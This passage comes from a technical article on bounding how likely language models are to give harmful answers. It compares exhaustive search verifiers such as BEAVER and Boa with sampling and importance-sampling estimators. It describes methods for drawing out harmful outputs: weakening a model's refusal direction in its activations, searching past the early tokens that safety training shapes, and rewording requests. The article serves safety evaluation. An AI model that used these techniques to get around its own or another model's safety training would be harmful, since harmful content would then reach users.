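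To save computation, BEAVER doesn't add all of the roughly 150,000 tokens in a modern vocabulary as children at each expansion. It keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 99% probability, and never more than 500. It also limits the frontier to 10,000 prefixes. These limits affect what these runs can prove, but the bounds on H remain valid because BEAVER counts everything it drops as unresolved mass.

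For the existence question, every dropped branch must also have a probability below τ. A token that BEAVER drops at the root could have a probability of almost 0.01, ten times the tolerance on the code and toxicity tasks. If the total dropped mass is below the tolerance, no single dropped branch can exceed it. The dropped mass averaged 0.0015 for privacy, below that task's tolerance of 0.01, but it averaged 0.024 for code and 0.018 for toxicity, both above the tolerance for those tasks.

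### Passes and time

BEAVER averaged 19 passes per prompt for privacy, 1,139 for code and 538 for toxicity. A code prompt took 133 seconds and a toxicity prompt 123 seconds, with 32 prompts running at once on one GPU, or two for the largest model. On the toxicity task, the judge took up 73% of the time because BEAVER ran this classifier on every node in the trie.

Running prompts in parallel reduced the average to 4.7 seconds per code prompt, or about 240 passes per second. At that rate, the 2 million passes that might be needed for τ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 200 would take a little over two hours. The actual time would be longer because passes on longer prefixes are slower.

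The search also needed far less computation than the limit L/τ allows. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B at three tolerances, with a budget large enough for it to finish on every prompt. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on H.

| Tolerance | L/τ | Passes, code | Gap, code | Passes, toxicity | Gap, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 218.5 | 0.393 | 81.9 | 0.268 |
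| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,160.5 | 0.247 | 561.3 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 320,000 | 6,125.5 | 0.153 | 4,067.5 | 0.178 |

The search needed between 1% and 7% of the maximum number of passes. To reach the maximum, a model's output would have to split into about 1/τ equally likely paths within the first few tokens and then continue along each one with near certainty.

But the gap closes slowly. On toxicity, the last tenfold reduction in tolerance took seven times as many passes and narrowed the gap by only a fifth. On code, 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved at the lowest tolerance.

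The decoding rule makes a large difference. These runs used the model's full distribution at temperature 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues instead verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the number of open code prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the average number of passes fell from 1,134 to 305. Under greedy decoding, BEAVER needed 27 passes and left no prompts open.

### Comparisons with sampling and with a different order

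Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses at random. The verifier calculates the exact probability of each new response, has the judge label the response, and adds the probability to the harmful or acceptable total. Its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's, but repeated responses don't tighten them, and each draw takes one model pass per token.

Both verifiers had the same budget. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier, which used 4.4 times as many passes. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 281 prompts risky and the sampling verifier proved 52. On code, BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many risky, and the sampling verifier used 1.5 times as many passes. On privacy, the two reached almost the same verdicts because most of the probability lies on a few short responses, but the sampling verifier used 13 times as many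 passes.

This comparison doesn't apply to statistical estimates of H, which use random samples as evidence and don't need to add up the probabilities of separate responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the theorem about order by running a version of BEAVER that favoured the parts of the tree where the judge had already found harm. On the code and toxicity tasks, with the two models they tried, this version took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many passes as standard BEAVER to reach the same tolerance. It proved only one or two more prompts risky per task. It also proved up to 19 more prompts safe, because some of its extra passes went to prefixes below the tolerance, which BEAVER normally skips.

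### Why total harm is harder to bound

An existence search can discard any branch with probability below τ, regardless of what it contains, but a bound on H has to allow for the possibility that every completion in the discarded branches is harmful. To prove that H is at most 0.1, a verifier must find harmless completions with a total probability of at least 0.9. How many completions this takes depends on how widely the model spreads its probability.

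The usual measure of this spread is entropy, the average of −log μ(c) over responses drawn at random from the model, given in nats when the logarithm is natural. A distribution with an entropy of E nats is about as spread out as one with e^E equally likely outcomes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert the entropy per token in the same way and call the result the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. On science and mathematics exam questions, they measured branching factors between 1.23 and 1.31 for four models trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

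Even a small entropy per token compounds over a long response. An entropy of 0.3 nats per token corresponds to a branching factor of 1.35. Over 200 tokens the entropy adds up to 60 nats, so the model spreads its probability over about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, typical completions, each with a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. The basis for calling these completions typical is a result from Yang and colleagues, who show that in a long random response, the average −log probability per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that response.

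The unresolved probability mass grows with response length. At 0.3 nats per token, a typical prefix's probability falls below 0.001 after about 23 tokens and below 10⁻⁴ after about 31. BEAVER stops expanding a prefix when its probability falls below τ, which leaves all its continuations unresolved. Lowering τ by a factor of ten extends the search by only about eight tokens but can take up to ten times as many passes. Following typical responses for 200 tokens would require a τ of about 10⁻²⁶.

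An existence search at τ = 10⁻⁴ can finish on 200-token responses because almost every response of that length is below the threshold. To reach it, a 200-token completion needs an average token probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.955. A memorised passage or a stock refusal can be that predictable, but a typical answer is not. The search proves that no harmful completion reaches the threshold, but it may leave nearly all of the model's probability unexamined.

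Real responses vary greatly in entropy. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, estimated the total entropy of whole responses for three model families, sampling at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the averages were:

| Task | Entropy of a whole response, in nats |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41 to 108 |
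| Coding | 16 to 126 |
| Sentence completion | 112 to 513 |
| Stories | 454 to 892 |

The lowest figure, for Gemma-3-12B writing code, corresponds to about ten million equally likely responses. The highest, for the same model writing stories, corresponds to about 10³⁸⁷.

Training a model to follow instructions reduces the number of plausible next tokens but also tends to make responses longer, so it doesn't always make the model's tree smaller. Cheng and colleagues found that for Gemma-3-12B's stories, the branching factor fell from 8.7 to 2.2 while the total entropy rose by 29%. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor often declines as a response goes on, so later tokens may add less entropy than early ones, though they still add some.

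Even refusals are hard to certify. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues had the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking write out its reasoning, then ran BEAVER on the final answers that could follow it. In 301 cases on the toxicity task, the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved the answer safe in only one of these cases and risky in nine. It left the other 291 undecided, largely because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each with a probability below 0.001.

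### Hardness in the worst case

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied how hard these questions can become for models designed to be difficult. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, they asked whether a given recurrent network assigns any string a probability above a given threshold. Recurrent networks are an older kind of language model that updates a fixed-size set of numbers after each token.

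Without a length cap, no program can correctly decide for every network whether a likely string exists. Chen and colleagues showed how to build a network that imitates any chosen computer program. The network gives some string a probability of at least 0.25 if the program halts, and gives every string a probability below 0.12 if the program runs forever. A general method for finding likely strings would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

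If the network is certain to stop eventually, the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, and a program can determine whether any string's probability is above the threshold. The program checks the strings one by one and keeps a running total of their probabilities. It returns yes if it finds a string above the threshold, and no once the remaining probability is too small for any unchecked string to exceed the threshold. This can take extraordinarily long, because no computable function bounds the length of the most probable string.

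The problem is NP-complete when the limit on length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. A proposed string is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also quickly solve every formula that a SAT solver might face. Nobody knows such a method. Chen and colleagues also proved that, unless one exists, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the highest probability in every case.

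Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved similar results for any kind of model that generates text token by token and whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute. Their construction starts from a logical formula with m variables. The model first assigns each variable a value by writing 0 or 1 with equal probability. If these values satisfy the formula, the model stops, and the completion has probability 2⁻ᵐ. Otherwise it adds one of two extra tokens at random before stopping, which halves the probability. A completion with probability 2⁻ᵐ therefore exists only if the formula has a solution.

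This is compatible with the limit of L/τ passes, because the threshold in the construction is exponentially small. With 100 variables, τ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and L/τ is about 10³². At a fixed τ such as 10⁻⁴, the number of passes grows only in proportion to the length cap.

The mass question is harder still. In the same construction, suppose a judge labels a response harmful if the model stops right after the m digits. The harm mass is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing H exactly means counting every solution. This is at least as hard as finding out whether any solution exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero. Pachet and Roy prove that computing this total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any counting problem whose individual solutions are quick to check.

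They contrast this with Markov models, in which the next token depends only on a limited state. Prefixes that lead to the same state have identical continuations, so a program can handle them together and compute such totals efficiently. A language model's next token can depend on everything before it, so in general the program must treat each prefix separately. A trained model may be much easier to analyse than one built from a logical formula, but a verifier that relies on probability alone has no general shortcut to the total.

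## What do harmless samples rule out, compared with search?

Harmless samples can put an upper bound on the harm mass H, with a stated chance of error. Sampling from a language model draws each completion with a known probability μ, so a tester can calculate how unlikely it would be to see only harmless samples if harm were common. The bound is not certain, because the next response could always be harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues are therefore right that estimates based on sampling "offer no sound guarantees", if a guarantee has to be certain.

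### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n independent responses to one prompt and the judge labels all of them harmless. Each response is harmless with probability 1 − H, so a clean run has probability (1 − H)ⁿ. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate, usually 5%, and finds the value of H at which a clean run would happen only that often:

(1 − H)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives H = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

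The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 300 harmless responses, the tester can say with 95% confidence that H is at most 1%.

"95% confidence" means that if H were above 3/n, all n samples would be harmless less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that H has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. That probability would also depend on what the tester knew about the model beforehand.

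The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and also covers runs with some harmful responses. The interval's upper limit is the value of H above which so few harmful responses would be too unlikely, and its lower limit is the value below which so many would be too unlikely. For ten harmful responses in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. This interval is two-sided, so it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to single prompts. For a clean run, its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

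Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial shows no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. The exact limit is 28%, so more than a quarter of patients might still lose hearing despite the treatment. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

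The bound can also be far too high. Regulators require drug companies to use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make them look more common than they are. After 300 harmless samples, a model that never gives a harmful answer gets the same bound as one that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000.

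The calculation uses only the judge's labels, so a tester can do it for a model whose weights and token probabilities are secret, but the samples must be independent and come from the same prompt and decoding rule.

### Ruling out one likely completion

The same samples answer the existence question. Suppose there is a harmful completion c with μ(c) ≥ τ. Each sample is c with probability at least τ, so the chance that all n samples miss it is at most

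(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nτ)

If a harmful completion has probability above τ, the chance that 3/τ independent samples all miss it is less than e⁻³, or just under 5%. So if that many samples contain no harmful completion, the tester can rule out one with probability above τ at 95% confidence. The common claim that sampling cannot show that no likely harmful completion exists is therefore wrong, unless "show" means "prove with certainty".

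If the tester can compute probabilities, the samples don't have to be harmless. Any harmful completion above τ would probably have appeared among them, so the tester only needs to check that each harmful completion that did appear has a probability below τ. On the toy tree at τ = 0.05, the tester needs 60 samples, and because H is 0.052, there is a 96% chance that at least one is harmful. The most likely harmful completion has a probability of only 0.03, so the tester can still correctly conclude that none reaches 0.05. The check also works for the thousand paraphrases with a total probability of 0.4, where nearly every batch of samples would contain a harmful completion.

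Reducing the chance of error to δ takes ln(1/δ)/τ samples. A one-in-a-million chance of error therefore requires about 13.8/τ samples, only 4.6 times as many as a 5% chance, but no number of samples reduces the chance to zero.

### Cost compared with search

Each sampled token takes one forward pass, so 3/τ samples of L tokens take up to 3L/τ passes. A search that uses only the reach probability takes fewer than L/τ passes. The table compares the two for τ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 200. Its entries are calculated from the formulas above and the previous section's limits, not measured.

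| | Random sampling | Search using μ(s) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passes to rule out a harmful completion with μ ≥ τ | 6 million | fewer than 2 million |
| Completions to judge | 30,000 | at most 10,000 |
| Chance of missing one that exists | up to 5% | zero |
| Passes to show that H is at most 0.1, at 0.3 nats per token | 5,800, with 95% confidence | out of reach, since τ would have to be about 10⁻²⁶ |

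In the worst case, search determines whether a likely harmful completion exists with no chance of error, using a third of the computation that sampling needs. The computation for both methods grows in proportion to L and to 1/τ, so the ratio stays the same for longer responses and lower thresholds.

In practice, search can reduce the number of passes by much more, because it expands a shared prefix once, while an ordinary sampler recomputes it for every response. For τ = 0.001 and a cap of 32 tokens, 3,000 samples could take 96,000 passes. At that tolerance, BEAVER averaged about 1,160 passes on the insecure-code prompts and 561 on the toxicity prompts.

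A tester can narrow this difference by adding two features of search to the sampler. The sampler can abandon a response once its prefix falls below τ, and it can store the next-token probabilities for every prefix it has processed so that it never runs the same pass twice. It then expands only prefixes with a probability of at least τ, all of which the search would also have to expand. The improved sampler therefore never needs more passes than the search, and it may need fewer because it can miss some branches. It is now a randomised version of the search, so a tester with access to the probabilities might as well run the search itself, unless the full search would take too much computation to finish.

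### Total harm in long responses

Sampling works better than search for the mass question because its bound of 3/n doesn't depend on response length, vocabulary size or the number of ways the model can phrase the same answer. A tester who wants to show that H is at most 0.1 needs 29 harmless samples, whether each has 20 tokens or 2,000.

BEAVER left 291 of a reasoning model's 301 planned refusals undecided. For each of those, 29 harmless answers would have put H below 0.1 with 95% confidence. BEAVER's budget of 2,500 passes is enough to generate 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if all 78 are harmless, H is below 0.038 with the same confidence.

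A random sample gives evidence about the completions that the tester didn't draw, whereas with search the tester has to treat every completion the search hasn't reached as possibly harmful.

Sampling bounds H poorly when harm is very rare. Nazeri and colleagues compared the Clopper-Pearson interval, computed from samples, with a search that looks for harmful completions and adds up their exact probabilities, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on H. They used four prompts and two models, Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, and allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was always zero and its upper bound ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. The search usually found some, but its lower bounds were never above about 10⁻⁶.

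The two results together still leave a wide range for H. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, at temperature 1.0 with top-k 10, H is between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052. If H is near the lower bound, ordinary sampling would need more than two million responses, on average, to produce one harmful response.

### Ten thousand samples per request

The experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much harm small samples miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. None contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and four other models in the same way, sampling at temperature 1.0. A small language model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

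| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

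Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to about 257 of the requests. By the rule of three, H for each of them is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, so no single harmful completion is more likely than that. A product that received such a request a million times a day could still give up to 300 harmful answers daily.

If each of the 313 requests' bounds has a 5% chance of error, about 16 of them could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, a tester can divide the 5% by 313, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 8.7/n. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests, so testing thousands of requests does not make it useless.

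Each bound covers one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Some rewrites changed the estimated H by several orders of magnitude. In a test on 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the rewrite with the highest estimated H for each request.

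### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate H with fewer. The tester draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, which produces harmful text more often than the target model does. Each harmful response then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much the proposal exaggerates its probability. If q(c) is the probability that the proposal generates c, the estimate from k samples is

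estimated H = (1/k) × sum of μ(c)/q(c) over the harmful samples

In the toy tree, the harmful answer after "Sure" has a probability of 0.03. If the proposal generates it with a probability of 0.6, each draw counts as 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05 of a harmful response. About 600 of 1,000 draws will be this answer, and they contribute 600 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.03 to the estimate, which matches the answer's true probability.

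Angell and colleagues built the proposal by weakening the target model's tendency to refuse. They found a direction associated with refusal by taking the average difference between the model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then partly removed that direction from the activations during generation. Weakening refusal too much makes the proposal produce text that the target rarely would, and the estimates become erratic. To limit this, they mixed the altered next-token probabilities with the original ones and switched back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They tuned these settings on 10% of the requests.

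The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a harm mass of about 10⁻⁴, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any harm.

Importance sampling is therefore useful for finding witnesses and measuring harm that the proposal can reach, but finding no harmful samples is much weaker evidence that harm is unlikely than it is in ordinary sampling. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal gives every harmful completion some chance of appearing. This is always true at temperature 1 without truncation, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But the chance may be so small that the completion never appears in practice.

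Suppose the proposal for the toy tree rarely produces answers that start with "Well" and gives each of the four harmful ones a probability of 10⁻⁵. Together, these four answers contribute 0.016 to H. In 96% of runs with 1,000 samples, none of them appears and the estimate leaves out the 0.016. In most of the other runs, one appears, counts as 400 harmful responses and raises the estimate by 0.4. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but it is too low in almost every run. If all the harmful answers started with "Well", most runs would return exactly zero.

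The rule of three still applies to a clean run, but it bounds the proposal's harm mass, not the target's. To bound the target's, the tester has to multiply by the largest possible value of μ(c)/q(c) among harmful completions. Mixing in the original probabilities limits this ratio. If the proposal uses an equal mixture for the first ten tokens and then switches to the target model, each of those ten tokens can at most double the ratio, so it can't exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The bound on H is then about 3,072/n. For a clean run of 1,000 samples, that is above 1, so the run rules nothing out. A thousand clean samples from the target itself would show that H is at most 0.003.

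Angell and colleagues report an estimate of zero that probably came from this kind of gap or from a very small H. For one request about demeaning people for their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly 0.0, while the estimate for one rewrite of the request was 0.14. The true H for the original can't be exactly zero, because the model gives every possible text some probability. When Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling, they left out requests that had produced no harm in 10,000 samples. The check therefore doesn't show how reliable the method is for those requests, where a clean result would matter most.

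In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested other importance-sampling methods on events whose probabilities were already known. The methods estimated how often a random prompt would lead a small model to output a particular token. The three models had one, two and four layers and always chose the most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. Earlier researchers had measured the chosen tokens' true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using about four billion random prompts per distribution. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no prompt that produced the token and returned zero.

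Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations, avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. An estimator that never returns zero can still be too low for a particular event, so it isn't an upper bound either.

### Predicting the first unsafe response

A company can't sample thousands of responses to each new prompt that users send. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead try to predict from the prompt how many responses a model can generate before an unsafe one appears. If responses are independent and the harm mass is H, this number averages 1/H, but there is a 10% chance that the first unsafe response comes within about the first 0.105/H responses. A lower bound of 100 responses that holds 90% of the time therefore corresponds to a harm mass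 of about 0.001.

Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the sampling budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so Davidov and colleagues adapted methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data. They first train a model to predict the number of safe responses. They then sample responses to a random subset of a second group of prompts and adjust the predictions until the bounds hold often enough. They are more likely to select prompts that need fewer samples, so they weight each selected prompt by the inverse of its selection probability to keep the results representative.

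The method was tested on Llama-3.2-1B with 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. The model completed each sentence from its first half, and the Detoxify classifier rated the toxicity of the result. The experiment used about 30 million responses, including 500 for every prompt in the training half of the data. The bounds were meant to hold for 90% of new prompts, and the adjusted bounds came close to this at every sampling budget. Without the adjustment, the predictions were lower than necessary, and a simpler way of dividing the budget produced invalid bounds when the budget was small.

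Once the system is trained, it can give a bound for a new prompt without sampling any responses to it. But the 90% applies to the whole collection of prompts, not to each prompt separately. The bounds could be wrong for all of the most dangerous prompts if those made up less than 10% of the total. Davidov and colleagues caution against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones. So for a particular prompt, a predicted bound of 1,000 responses is much weaker evidence than 1,000 harmless responses to that prompt.

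### Keeping the responses that differ most

Ordinary sampling from a well-trained model mostly returns the same refusal in slightly different words. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by starting many responses and finishing only a varied selection. To produce 16 responses, their program works in four stages:

- It generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses and keeps 256 of them.
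- It extends these by 64 tokens and keeps 64.
- It extends these by 128 tokens and keeps 16.
- It extends the last 16 by up to 256 tokens.

At each selection, the program looks for a group of partial responses that differ in meaning and whose tokens have a high average probability. It uses the model's internal activations to measure differences in meaning. It uses a judge only at the end, so the judge's blind spots don't affect the selection.

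Hajra and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the final responses was harmful. With 16 responses, the program's average success rate was 0.83, compared with 0.45 for ordinary sampling. With 64 responses, the rates were 0.96 and 0.70. Sampling 1,024 full responses also averaged about 0.96, so the program found harm for nearly as many requests in 8% to 29% of the time in the settings they measured.

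These comparisons match the number of finished responses, not the amount of computation. The 16-response version generates up to 94,208 tokens per request, equal to 184 full responses of 512 tokens. Ordinary sampling with that much computation would do better than 0.45. However, the 64-response version uses only slightly more computation than the 16-response version and nearly matches the success rate of 1,024 samples.

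If the program finds no harmful response, the rule of three does not apply, because the final responses are not independent samples from the model. The 1,024 openings are independent, but the program discards nearly all of them before completing them. It chooses which to discard by similarity and average token probability, neither of which gives an upper bound on the harm that might follow.

The method relies on harmful responses differing in meaning from refusals. Hajra and colleagues found this for most of the prompts they examined, but they describe it as an empirical observation, not a guarantee. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model, 1,024 ordinary samples included a harmful response for 56% of the requests from one benchmark, while the program's 64 responses included one for 43%. So for at least 13% of the requests, the program found no harmful response even though ordinary sampling did.

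## What happens when a learned harm score guides the search?

Two systems from 2026 use the meaning of an unfinished response to decide where to search next, which neither BEAVER nor an ordinary sampler does. Boa, which Lin and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference, has a language model score possible continuations and tries to determine whether a likely harmful completion exists. The program that Nazeri and colleagues published in July takes its score from the internal activations of the model under test and adds up harm to get a lower bound on H.

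### The jailbreak oracle problem

In computer science, an oracle is an imagined device that always answers one type of question correctly. Lin and colleagues ask for an oracle that can determine whether a likely harmful completion exists for any model, prompt, decoding rule, judge and likelihood threshold. It would return either Sat with a witness, meaning an example of such a completion, or Unsat if none exists.

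Their threshold depends on the length n of the response, because a fixed one low enough for long responses would let almost any short one through. To keep it apart from the fixed τ, call it θ(n):

θ(n) = ε × ℒ(n)

Here ℒ(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a random response that has at least n tokens. The user chooses ε, which Lin and colleagues set to 10⁻⁴ in most experiments.

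On the toy tree, a random response begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.90, so that prefix contributes 0.90 × 0.90 to the average. The average for one word is therefore 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.817, and θ(1) is about 0.00008. When all responses have at least n tokens, the average is the chance that two independent responses begin with the same n tokens.

For real models this chance shrinks quickly. Yang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions can have a branching factor as low as 1.2 at the start of a response. If it stayed at 1.2 and all the plausible tokens were equally likely, the thresholds would be:

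| Length n | Average probability ℒ(n) | θ(n) at ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.58 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 tokens | 0.026 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 tokens | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 200 tokens | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

These are rough estimates. The branching factor tends to fall as a response goes on, and a few very common openings would raise the average.

Lin and colleagues write that ε = 10⁻⁴ corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That doesn't follow from their definition, because ε compares a harmful response with a typical response of the same length, and any one typical response is itself rare. In the table, a 200-token response that just reaches the threshold would appear about once in 7 × 10¹⁹ generations. Sampling could not rule out such a response, because doing so would take 3/θ samples, or about 2 × 10²⁰.

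The experiments also depart from the definition in how they measure ℒ(n). This average is defined for the prompt under test, but Lin and colleagues estimated it from responses to randomly selected harmless prompts. Refusals are often more uniform than answers to ordinary questions, so the average may be much higher for a prompt that the model refuses. In that case, the search used a lower threshold than the definition requires.

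### How Boa searches

Boa begins by sampling ten complete responses in the ordinary way. It stops if the judge labels one harmful and the response reaches the threshold for its length. Otherwise it starts a search with a priority queue of prefixes, which initially holds every first token that the decoding rule allows. It then repeats these steps:

- It takes the prefix with the highest priority and extends it by each token that the decoding rule allows.
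- It discards an extended prefix if its reach probability is below θ(n) for its current length.
- From each remaining prefix, it generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. If one is harmful, Boa returns it as a witness.
- If none is, it averages the scores that a judge gives the continuations, and puts the prefix in the queue with that average as its priority.

The search ends when it finds a witness, when the queue is empty or when ten minutes have passed.

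If Boa drew the trial continuations from the model's own probabilities, most would be refusals. Research suggests that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. So for the first 20 tokens, Boa chooses with equal probability among the tokens that pass the likelihood test. After that, it samples from the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent.

The judge for finished responses gives a yes-or-no label, which provides little information about a response that has barely begun, so Lin and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to make it return a number. In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the scale runs from 1 for a complete refusal to 10 for a response that does exactly what the prompt asked. To save time, the current version first looks for common refusal phrases and then uses a language model to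 check whether the text is a refusal. Text that either check identifies as a refusal gets a very low priority but stays in the queue, because models sometimes refuse and then comply.

The score therefore affects only the order in which Boa searches branches, and only the likelihood test discards any. An average over ten continuations can easily miss the harm in a branch where one continuation in a thousand is harmful, but at worst this makes Boa open the branch late.

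The 2025 version of Boa instead used a block list of 22 words and never followed a token on it. Lin and colleagues made the list by collecting refusals from several models, extracting the most frequent words, and editing the result. Across nearly 1,500 prompts, words such as "cannot", "ethical" and "illegal" each appeared in more than half of all refusals. But harmful answers contain these words too. Several of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues collected open with a warning that the request is illegal, so a search with the block list could not have found them.

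The 2025 version, which used the block list, reported far more negative answers. On Llama 2, a model that refuses very readily, the search finished within the 25-minute limit without finding a witness for 93.3% of 90 prompts. The paper presented these as prompts for which a jailbreak is impossible within the likelihood budget. A simpler explanation is that most of Llama 2's likely responses contain a listed word, so the search discarded them and soon had nothing left to explore. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 31.1% of the searches timed out in the 2025 version and 69.5% in the current one. The two versions used different prompts, time limits and hardware, so the block list may not account for all the difference.

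Scoring also takes a lot of computation. Ten continuations of 200 tokens need up to 2,000 forward passes for each child, whereas BEAVER uses one pass to expand a whole node. Many continuations end sooner, and Boa stores judged responses and reuses them for prefixes they share. Still, even refusals of 23 tokens, the average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, would require about 230 passes per child. The extra computation may be worthwhile when a witness exists. When none exists, the search has to open the same prefixes regardless of order, so scoring only delays the negative answer.

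### What Boa found

Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 harmful prompts from two public test sets, JailbreakBench and the chemical and biological category of HarmBench. Each model used its default decoding rule. The three largest models ran with their weights compressed to lower precision, so their results are for the compressed versions.

They compared Boa with random sampling and with beam search. Sampling continued until it found a harmful response or had processed as many tokens as Boa, and beam search used the same stopping rule. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of prompts out of 128:

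| Model | Sampling | Beam search | Boa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 117 | 108 | 122 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 18 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Boa found harm for more prompts than either alternative on every model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it found harm for twice as many prompts as sampling did. On three models, it led sampling by only three prompts, and that lead might not appear again in a second run because both methods involve chance.

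These searches are small compared with the sampling experiments. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B and found harmful responses for 74% of their requests, while Boa found them for 24% of its requests in ten minutes. The requests, judges and decoding rules all differ, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods. But they suggest that Boa's failure to find a harmful response in ten minutes is weak evidence that none exists.

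For the same model, Boa found harmful completions for more prompts as the threshold fell, from 16 at ε = 1 to 31 at 10⁻⁴ and 40 at 10⁻⁸. At ε = 1, a witness has to be at least as likely as the average response to a harmless prompt, cut to the same length, and one in eight prompts still had one. Lowering ε also lets more branches survive the likelihood test, so the search covers a smaller share of them in ten minutes.

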